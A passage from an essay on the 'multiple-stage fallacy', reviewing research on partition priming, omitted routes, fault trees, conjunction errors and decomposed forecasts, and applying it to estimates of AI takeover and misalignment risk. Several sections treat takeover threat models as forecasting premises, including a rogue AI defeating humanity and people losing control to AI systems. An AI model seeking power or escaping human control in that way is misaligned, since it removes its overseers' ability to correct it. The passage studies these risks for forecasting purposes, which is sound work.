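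*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the original experiments with 603 Americans online. The originals were small, with between 42 and 144 people in each. In one, participants learned that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants, read part of a recommendation letter for one applicant, and estimated her chances of being hired. In another, they chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular stock rose more that day than the other 29 in the Dow Jones index.

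| Question | Equal shares (yes/no wording, list wording) | Answers in the original | Answers in Ding and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (medians) | 50%, 14% | 30%, 15% | 24%, 15% |
| The hottest day is a weekday (means) | 50%, 71% | 61%, 72% | 57%, 67% |
| The applicant gets a job (medians) | 50%, 10% | 40%, 23% | 70%, 50% |
| Share of people taking the bet | 50%, 3% | 23%, 11% | 21%, 24% |

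The weekday question is a useful check because there the list wording has the higher equal share, and it produced the higher answers. In the replication, neither the bet nor a question about the probability of the stock rising most showed an effect. Ding and Feldman called their replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than the original, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records it as mixed. The pull towards one half was also far from universal. Of the people who saw the yes/no wording of the Sunday question, only 19% answered within five points of 50%, and a third answered close to one seventh.

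Experts show the same drift. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this kind of estimation, how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them assigned probabilities to five ranges, one of which was above 1,000. The others were given five ranges, four of which were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

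Knowledge reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen also asked business students to assign probabilities to four ranges for the year-end values of two stock indexes. Some students had one range covering values of 4,000 or below, and others had three ranges covering the same values. For the Jakarta index, which the students knew nothing about, the median probabilities for 4,000 or below were 25% and 75%, exactly what an equal split among the four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, they were 25% and 50%.

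*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted average of the support for the event and its equal share, the probability it would have if all the options were equally likely. Fox and Clemen's medians give rough estimates of the weights. Among the society's members, raising the equal share by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, raised the median answer by 15 points, so the equal share had a weight of about a quarter. The same calculation gives it a weight of 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta.

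Fox and Clemen think that people start from equal shares and then don't adjust far enough. Drawing attention to more possibilities doesn't seem to be enough to cause the effect. When they asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would top a business-school ranking, naming Harvard, Chicago and other likely winners inside that one category did not raise the answer, but giving each school its own category did. Letting people express their uncertainty as a range doesn't help much, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence on the categories when people gave a lower and an upper probability.

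People did not estimate a sequence of stages and multiply the probabilities in any of these experiments, so applying the results to product estimates is an inference. The inference is reasonable because each stage is normally a yes/no question, for which an equal share is one half. Fox and Levav, in *Partition-Edit-Count*, found that people often judge conditional probabilities by ruling out the cases the condition excludes and counting the rest. For a stage that either happens or doesn't, two cases remain. If a forecaster gives equal shares a weight of a quarter, as the society's members did, a stage with a true probability of 0.9 is estimated at 0.8, and six such stages multiply to 26% instead of 53%.

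How the question is laid out may then matter, as well as the number of stages. A six-stage scenario has seven possible endings, because it can fail at any of the six stages or succeed at all of them. Someone with no relevant knowledge who divides probability equally among those endings gives success a 14% chance. If the same person instead answers six yes/no questions with 50% each and multiplies the six probabilities, they give success a 1.6% chance.

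## Routes left out, and the opposite error with lists of alternatives

The remaining fault on Yudkowsky's list is leaving out routes to the outcome that skip a stage. This makes the product too low even if every conditional probability is correct.

### What a product leaves out

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a town will flood this winter, and lists three stages: heavy rain (50%), the river rising over its embankment (40%) and the pumps failing to cope (50%). The product is 10%, and all three numbers are correct. But melting snow could raise the river in a winter without heavy rain, and in a rainy winter the drains could flood the town even if the embankment held.

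| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, river over the embankment, pumps fail | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |
| No heavy rain, but snow lifts the river over the embankment, pumps fail | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Heavy rain, embankment holds, drains flood the town | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 3% |
| Any of the three | 10% + 2.5% + 3% | 15.5% |

The probabilities add because no two of these routes can happen in the same winter. In general, the probability of an outcome is the sum over all its exclusive routes, and a product estimate is just one term of that sum. For an outcome C with two earlier stages A and B:

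P(C) = P(A and B and C) + P(A and not B and C) + P(not A and B and C) + P(not A and not B and C)

With *n* earlier stages there are 2^*n* terms.

Omitting a route can only make a product too low, whereas hedging can push it in either direction. If the omitted routes account for a share *s* of the outcome's probability, a product with perfect stage probabilities equals 1 − *s* times the right answer. In the flood example, *s* is about 35%. The product would be too low by a factor of ten if *s* were 90%, which is possible when the listed chain is one of a great many ways to reach a broad outcome. For example, the chance that a particular person's ancestors would all meet and have exactly the children they did is tiny, but there would still have been a next generation if they had met other people instead.

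A forecaster can recover some of the missing probability by wording the stages more broadly. The river rises over the embankment, for any reason, in 25% of winters. Multiplying that by the 50% for the pumps gives 12.5%, which covers the first two routes.

### How much the omitted routes matter for takeover

Aron T thought the omitted routes mattered little. He condensed Carlsmith's estimate into five premises: people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) by 2070, they have strong incentives to do so, alignment is hard, people deploy the systems in ways that lead them to seek power, and the systems take over. In theory, these premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, but he argued that such a catastrophe mostly implies the premises, so combinations with a false premise add little to its probability. His one exception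 was the premise that alignment is hard, because he could imagine people losing control to a large network of AI systems that were each aligned.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, sees many more ways to reach catastrophe. He said in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) that most possible outcomes are ruinous. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares as its example of a disjunctive one. It calls both kinds simplifications, because a real disaster might need A and B together, or C alone.

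The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a single stage can cover several alternatives. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If a stage requires only that AI outperform people, it covers all these possibilities, and a forecaster accounts for them by giving the stage a high probability. Routes are left out only if the stage is limited to one particular advantage. Aron T's premises are broad, so his conclusion is plausible for them, but it wouldn't carry over to a list with narrower stages.

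### Survival as the outcome that needs everything to go right

Soares argued that humanity has to hit a small target to survive, in reply to people who said he seemed to expect it to hit one in order to destroy itself. He listed about fifteen things that need to go right. There has to be a workable way to use early AGI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out. People need to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the research before there is an AGI to study. The organisations must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not leak the technology. He put the chance of ruin from misalignment above 90%.

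Catastrophe is disjunctive if survival needs all fifteen, because any one failure is enough to cause it. This describes the same model as saying that survival is conjunctive. Anyone who multiplies the chances of success to get a low probability of survival has therefore made a product estimate, which can have the same faults as Silver's.

Soares raised this objection himself. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, since solving one problem suggests that humanity can solve the others. He concluded that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

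Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it solves each of ten problems with probability 0.95. Otherwise it solves each with probability 0.3. The overall chance of solving any one problem is then 36.5%, and multiplying ten of those chances together, as if the problems were independent, gives 0.004%. The correct chance of solving all ten is 6%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent.

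So Soares's pessimism depends mainly on one judgement, that humanity won't become much more competent at handling AGI than it is at handling everything else. His main evidence was the American government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing. One can dispute how much that response reveals about AGI, but the length of the list has little bearing on that question.

The list also leaves out routes to survival. Soares mentioned two. People might learn to copy human brains into computers before they build AGI, and very good technical solutions might make up for badly run organisations. A commenter called titotal pointed to a third. The model relies on the unlisted premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI could fail, people might survive even with several of the fifteen conditions unmet. Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the post, answered that human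 intelligence is weak competition. He noted that in the board game Go, only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. This supports giving the missing stage a high probability, but the stage still belongs on the list.

### The same charge against pessimists

In Zack M. Davis's online dialogue on generalisation, the sceptic Simplicia accuses the pessimist Doomimir of the multiple-stage fallacy. Doomimir has argued that perhaps two dozen things will change as AI systems go from being weaker than people, who can still correct them, to being stronger. He thinks people would have to handle every change correctly at the first attempt, and that they won't be able to.

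Simplicia replies that a claim with a true probability of 0.9 can be split into 24 parts that must all be true. Someone who gives each part 0.95 and treats them as independent gets 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. To get back to 0.9, each part would need about 0.996, which looks overconfident. She adds that a similar argument would have ruled out programs that make attractive pictures, since such a program has to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Those programs exist because the problems weren't independent. Doomimir calls her question stupid and doesn't answer it.

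One reader of the dialogue objected that nobody got image generation right at the first attempt. Early programs produced bizarre pictures, and people could keep improving the programs because a bad picture does no great harm. This is a good objection to the analogy, because image generators show that one underlying ability can satisfy a long list of requirements, but not that developers could have satisfied the list without practice.

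Another reader supported Simplicia with the example of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones is one third, not one third multiplied by itself a hundred times. A third reader questioned whether the single critical attempt has to happen at all. If safeguards improve along with the systems, an AI that would be lethal today might not be lethal by the time it arrives, and the same could be true of its successors. The reader thought controlling superintelligent AI was as doubtful as aligning it, but control is another route to survival that Doomimir's argument leaves out.

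Doomimir never multiplies anything, so the number of changes doesn't show that he committed the fallacy. Simplicia's charge is correct if he has judged the two dozen problems separately, as though solving the first twenty would reveal nothing about the other four. He could answer it by explaining why methods that handle some of the changes would still fail on the rest.

### Adding up too many alternatives

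A forecaster who lists alternative routes can make the opposite mistake. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × ... × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Twenty routes at 2% each give a combined chance of 33%. If the true chance of each is 0.5%, the correct combined chance is 9.5%. An error of 1.5 percentage points looks harmless in any single route, and it is easy to make. With λ = 0.7, the hedging model from the previous section turns 0.5% into 2.4%.

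This reverse multiple-stage error is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to the probability that the outcome doesn't happen. For the outcome not to happen, all twenty routes have to fail. The forecaster gives each failure a probability of 98% when it should be 99.5%, so the product of these probabilities is too low.

Ignoring dependence between the routes has a similar effect. Suppose that all twenty need the same condition, which has a 10% chance of being met, and that each route then has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each route has a 2% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Assuming that the routes are independent would overstate this chance as 33%. The same assumption makes a chain of linked events look too unlikely.

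Analysts seldom write out such a sum. More often they say that the case for an outcome is disjunctive and leave listeners to form their own impression of the total, which is harder to check than a written sum.

### Fault trees

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they published in 1978 on how people respond to incomplete lists of alternatives. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups got trees with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably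 didn't cover all the possibilities.

If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added to "other" everything that the first group assigned to those branches. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and tree | People | Average share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
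| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a second study, people given a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This is similar to the error Yudkowsky described, since people tend to leave out the probability of routes they don't see.

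The last column comes from other participants' answers, not repair records, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. The pull towards equal shares may explain part of the result, because reducing seven categories to four raises the equal share of "other" from 14% to 25%. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations and identified the ease with which causes come to mind as a broad threat to such estimates. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to could add to the error. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

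### Support theory and its reversals

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation. People assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is

*s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A))

where *s* is the support, or strength of evidence, that the description brings to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they called unpacking, is supposed to raise its support. If H has a support of 2 and A has 8, H gets 20%. If unpacking H doubles its support to 4, it gets 33%, although the event is the same.

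Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% with the shorter list, but the diagnoses it covered got a total of 69% with the longer one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

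A second test is closer to how an analyst might add up routes to catastrophe. The researchers described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, each of whom judged the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages added up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto each judged either the chance of surviving the hospital stay or the chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%. So the excess appeared when there were several alternatives and each doctor judged only one.

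Later experiments often failed to find the effect of unpacking, or found the reverse. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 British and American students questions such as how likely it is that a cheerful girl who loves stuffed animals hates some types of pets. Some versions named a typical example first ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and others named an atypical one ("horses"). The average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical one and 44.6% with an atypical one. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, reported the same pattern and concluded that support theory, as it stood, could not explain it.

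*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that added detail can make an event seem less likely, especially if people would have thought of the details anyway. Detail makes the description harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of its parts, as if they were averaging the two. A direct estimate for a long list of routes can therefore be too low.

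Most of these reversals concern one judgement about a reworded event. The reverse multiple-stage error comes from adding separate judgements, so the 164% is better evidence for it. Even then, the parts can add up to less than 100%, under conditions that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. The risk is probably greatest when each route is unlikely, because hedging then raises every estimate, and when nothing constrains the total. The physicians at Stanford knew that their answers had to add up to 100%. An analyst who lists ways for a catastrophe to happen has no such check unless "no catastrophe" is also on the list.

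### What this means for misuse and misalignment

An analyst could describe misalignment as a single chain of stages and misuse as a list of actors and methods, such as terrorists with an engineered virus, a government with automated weapons, or criminals attacking a power grid. A list tends to make an estimate too high and a chain tends to make it too low, so both errors would make misuse look more likely relative to misalignment.

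Suppose each danger has a true probability of 10%, and the analyst hedges with λ = 0.7 throughout. If asked directly, the analyst would estimate about 18% for each. Splitting misalignment into six equal stages lowers the estimate to 6.2%, as in the previous section's example, while splitting misuse into twenty equally likely, independent routes raises it to 39%. Misuse would then look more than six times as likely as misalignment.

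The bias can also favour the other conclusion. Soares listed about fifteen ways for things to go wrong with misalignment but mentioned misuse only in a parenthesis, saying that the remaining risks seemed much more moderate if humanity got through everything else. He may be right, but readers who compare this list with a single danger whose routes are not listed are like the students who saw the shortened fault tree. Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. For AI risk, that would mean listing the alternative routes to misalignment as well as its stages, and listing the stages that each route to misuse requires.

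## Evidence on whether splitting a forecast makes it less accurate

Each fault on Yudkowsky's list is a reason to distrust an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages, but direct estimates are biased too. When psychologists ask people for the chance that several events will all happen, the answers are usually too high, so multiplying may correct an error instead of causing one.

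### Judging several events at once

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes some of the bets that Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people in *On the subjective probability of compound events*. One bet paid out if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Most people preferred a bet with a 48% chance, which paid out if seven draws in a row were red from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back after the draw. They also preferred the single draw to a bet with a 52% chance, which paid out if at least one of seven draws was red from a bag that was 10% red.

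Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people starting from the probability of one draw and adjusting too little for the number of draws. The bets' chances of winning differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

Later work shows that the error can be large. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), Fischhoff showed people three spinners and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. He compared their answers with Bar-Hillel's results and with those in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1971).

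| Chance of each of three independent events | Correct chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | | | 8% |

Fischhoff's participants estimated the chance that several spinners would all land on black. That chance can't be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, but only 22% of participants always kept their answers within this limit. Other participants had to colour in three blank spinners so that the chance of all three landing on black was 25%. They blackened about 40% of each, which gives a 6% chance. Describing the spinners as a chemical leak from a landfill, a person's exposure to it and a resulting illness made little difference.

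The same people judged single spinners fairly accurately, so multiplying their own answers would have made their overall estimates much more accurate. They also did better with one spinner that had a very small black sector than with three spinners that had the same chance overall. Fischhoff therefore advised against presenting an unlikely event as a combination of more likely ones. The error arises when people see a list of stages and combine them intuitively. It's less clear that someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly, without seeing such a list, makes the same mistake.

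In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) studied how people combine probabilities. They had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching repeated draws, then asked for the chance of drawing particular marbles from both of two boxes. The answers were 17 to 18 percentage points too high on average. More experience with the boxes didn't reduce the overestimate, but in a second experiment, memory aids for the separate probabilities did.

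Most of the students seemed to take an average that gave more weight to the less likely event. With 80% of the weight on the less likely event, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56%, but the correct figure is 40%. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Someone who combined Silver's six stages this way would have given Trump a 50% chance.

People sometimes go further and commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, to 142 students. Of these, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Practising physicians made the equivalent error about patients' symptoms 91% of the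 time.

The test closest to AI forecasting involved 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group's scenario added a stage, a Russian invasion of Poland as well as the suspension of relations, and their average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

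At least one of these averages must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The second group may have overestimated the probability of a scenario because it made a good story, or the first group may not have thought of an invasion. In that case, the first group's direct estimate left out one way the outcome could happen, as an estimate made by multiplying probabilities can.

Extra details also don't always have this effect. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that people commit the conjunction fallacy at least 80% of the time for some events and hardly ever for others. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description of Linda's personality, almost everyone ranked the possibilities correctly. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies for such questions, so no single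 correction would suit every direct estimate.

The bias reverses for disjunctive outcomes. Fischhoff asked people for the chance that at least one of twelve spinners would stop in the black. The average answer was 67%, although their estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6%. An analyst who judges a whole chain of stages and a whole list of alternative routes by feel is therefore likely to overestimate the chain's probability and underestimate the list's. Splitting with hedged numbers tends to produce the opposite errors. Whether splitting improves a comparison of misalignment with misuse depends on which errors are larger.

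### Split estimates of quantities

Most experiments that compare the two methods directly are about quantities, such as how much tobacco a country grows. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 business students up to five such questions. Half answered directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as how many people smoked and how many cigarettes they smoked a day, and the researchers combined the answers.

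Splitting a question produced less accurate answers than asking it directly in one of 13 comparisons, and significantly more accurate answers in nine. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split answers. Splitting helped most on the questions that students knew least about.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested a wider range of questions on 280 people, and the earlier result no longer looked like a general recommendation. The next table shows six of the ten questions. An error of 2 means a typical answer was either double or half the true figure.

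| Quantity | True value | Error of direct answers | Error of split answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

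Splitting made estimates more accurate for five of the six questions with very large answers, and less accurate for three of the four with smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong think that people have little feeling for very large numbers and can avoid them by working with smaller parts. They advise splitting only when the answer is extreme and people are very unsure of it.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can fail. People disagreed about each part as much as they had about the total, so the parts were no easier to judge. Errors in different parts also tended to go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review, warns of the same problem with multiplied estimates in general.

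*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a checklist of forecasting methods, reports that splitting reduces errors by 35% on average. This average is a poor guide to any particular case, since in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment splitting made one error about fifty times smaller and another nearly ten times larger.

Who does the splitting also matters. Armstrong and his colleagues chose parts about which people had fairly good general knowledge. In a small side test, 11 students split two of the problems themselves and did worse on both than 11 students who were given a ready-made split, though the differences were not statistically significant. A forecaster of AI catastrophe is in the same position as the students who did their own splitting, and must choose the stages as well as estimate them.

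### Split estimates of probabilities

Results about estimating quantities apply only partly to probabilities. Some factors in a quantity, such as the number of cigarettes a smoker has per day, can be greater than 1, so one factor may raise the product while another lowers it, but a stage probability can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. If most stages are likely and the forecaster hedges, the estimates for those stages will all be too low, so their errors can't cancel.

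MacGregor and Armstrong suggested that very small numbers cause the same difficulty as very large ones, because people replace them with numbers that sound more reasonable. Their example was an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, about one in a hundred million. Splitting might therefore make forecasts more accurate for events that really are very unlikely and less accurate for other events, though their experiments didn't include probabilities. This distinction is hard to apply to a dispute about AI catastrophe, because the two sides disagree about whether the probability is extreme.

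Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, did test probabilities. They gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions, some to answer directly and some through a related event. Someone unsure whether a city has a million inhabitants, for instance, could first ask whether it is a capital. If they give that 50%, and think the chance of a million inhabitants is 70% for a capital and 30% otherwise, the result is:

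0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%

The split answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. This is the best experimental evidence here for splitting a probability. But the method covers the cases where the related event does and doesn't happen, so it can't leave out a way for the outcome to occur. It also averages the two conditional answers, so hedging them can't push the result towards zero as it can when many probabilities are multiplied.

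The difference also matters for random error. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out mathematically how the random error in a split estimate depends on the errors in its parts. If a person's answers scatter around the right values with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the estimate about the city scatters by only about 8 points, because the errors in the two conditional answers partly cancel.

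Six stages at 89% each also multiply to 50%, but the same scatter at every stage makes the product vary by about 14 points. Estimates probably scatter less when the right answer is close to 100%. If the scatter at each stage were below about 7 points, the product would vary less than a direct estimate. Even then, it could be consistently too low, because reducing random error doesn't remove bias.

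*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models forecast the answers to subquestions as well as a main question. The subquestions had to be informative about the main question, but they didn't have to be about stages required for its outcome. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether thinking about related questions helps than of whether multiplying the probabilities of stages helps. The models also did their research for the subquestions two days later than for the main questions, so newer information could account for part of any improvement.

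The evidence on chains of stages is mostly anecdotal. A comment below Yudkowsky's post quotes someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, and who recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. Superforecasters are selected for their unusually accurate records, so their frequent use of the method is some evidence that it does no great harm when skilled forecasters use it. But they may have succeeded for other reasons, and it is unclear how many stages they used or whether they adjusted the product afterwards.

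### Measured stages and guessed stages

Kaufman used an example from business to defend forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. To estimate what share of the people who see an advertisement will buy something, companies list the steps leading to a purchase, estimate the share of people who get through each one, and multiply those shares. Kaufman wrote that these "conversion funnel" estimates aren't perfect but do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly. He gave no figures, but there is good reason to expect him to be right when the company has records.

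Drug development shows the reason more clearly. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter human trials, 600 pass the first phase, 200 of those pass the second, 120 pass the third, and regulators approve 100. The success rates are 60%, 33%, 60% and 83%, and their product is 10%, the share of the original drugs that won approval. The two must match because the number of drugs that pass each stage is the denominator of the next stage's success rate, so the intermediate counts cancel, as in the chain rule of probability.

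These rates are already conditional, so nobody has to imagine that a drug passed the earlier phases. The second-phase rate includes only drugs that passed the first, so it reflects whatever that success reveals about them. The rates also come from counts, which nobody can hedge. If some drugs reached approval without one of the phases, the overall approval rate would exceed the product of the phase rates and reveal the omitted route.

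Guesses lack these protections, even in the same field. For example, the clinical trial leaders guessed too optimistically, which made the product of their stage probabilities far too high, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy would make it too low.

Measured rates can still mislead. Multiplying the success rates for each phase is guaranteed to give the overall success rate only for the drugs that were counted, so the useful test is whether one decade's rates predict the next decade's approvals. The rates also need to come from the same group of drugs. Multiplying a first-phase rate for all drugs by a second-phase rate for cancer drugs doesn't give the success rate for either group. A drug with unusually weak early results may also have a much lower chance of approval than the average drug.

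Nuclear reactors are a harder case. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the chance of a serious accident, multiplying the probabilities along each chain of failures and adding up the chains. In one chain Fischhoff describes, a valve breaks unnoticed, an emergency requires it, and the backup valve is being serviced. Engineers can measure how often valves fail because there are many valves, but they usually measure each kind of failure separately, so the rates aren't automatically conditional on the earlier failures.

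Suppose a valve and its backup each fail one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of the first valve's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, both fail about one time in 900. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators at once. Good statistics for each generator would not have predicted this, because the danger came from a vulnerability they shared.

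Direct judgment isn't obviously better for reactors, though. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1974 that people underestimate how likely complex systems are to fail because each part seems reliable. A machine with 1,000 essential parts, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of failing, has almost a 10% chance of breaking down.

An AI takeover would be a one-off event, so there are no counts of how often similar events passed each stage. Forecasters can borrow a rate for some stages, such as how often companies release products with known defects, but they have to judge how similar the cases are. The success of funnels and drug statistics confirms that multiplying is sound when the inputs are good, which the chain rule already showed, but it gives little reason to trust guessed inputs. Direct estimates also lack such records, so their absence isn't an argument against splitting.

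### A ten-stage forecast about transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is one of the best-known AI forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Transformative AGI is defined as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

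| Stage, to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
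| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe economic depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The deadline is many years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but events since June 2023 bear on several of its stages. None of the five possible derailments has halted AI development. The forecast's probabilities of avoiding each one multiply to 38% for the whole period. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding all five to about 45%. AI software has improved quickly, and companies have spent heavily on chips and power.

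Suppose a critic treats this as enough to make the two software stages and the chip stage certain. With 45% for the derailments, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 4%. That increase is generous, because no one has yet met the paper's full requirements for those stages. The new estimate is low mostly because of the 16% for running costs, and raising that to 60% would bring the estimate to about 16%.

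A good argument for raising it is that by the third stage, the scenario already contains an AGI that learns faster than people, and such a system could work on making itself cheaper to run. It could also help design the robots and chip factories that the next two stages require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had conditioned on the earlier stages, but as with Kaufman's cryonics estimate, saying so doesn't show that they updated far enough. The argument has limits, because factories and power stations take years to build even if the designs are excellent.

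Hedging can't explain why the estimate is so low. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had hedged every number with λ = 0.7, undoing it would raise the probabilities of their likely stages but lower the 16% to about 9%, and the product would fall from 0.4% to 0.3%. The 16% and the links between the stages are therefore better targets for criticism than the combination of ten stages and numbers in the middle of the scale.

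### Why two failures are not a sample

Only one of Yudkowsky's two examples, Silver's forecast, can be checked against an outcome. Nobody knows yet whether revival after cryonic freezing will ever work, so Kaufman's estimate can illustrate the alleged fault without showing that it led to a wrong answer.

Silver's forecast became famous because Trump won, which makes it a biased choice of evidence. Suppose forecasters multiply stages to get a 2% chance for each of 1,000 different events, such as a candidate winning or a project succeeding, and every forecast is exactly right. About 20 of the events will still happen, and critics could cite them as failures of the method. The other 980 or so would not happen, as expected, and would attract little attention.

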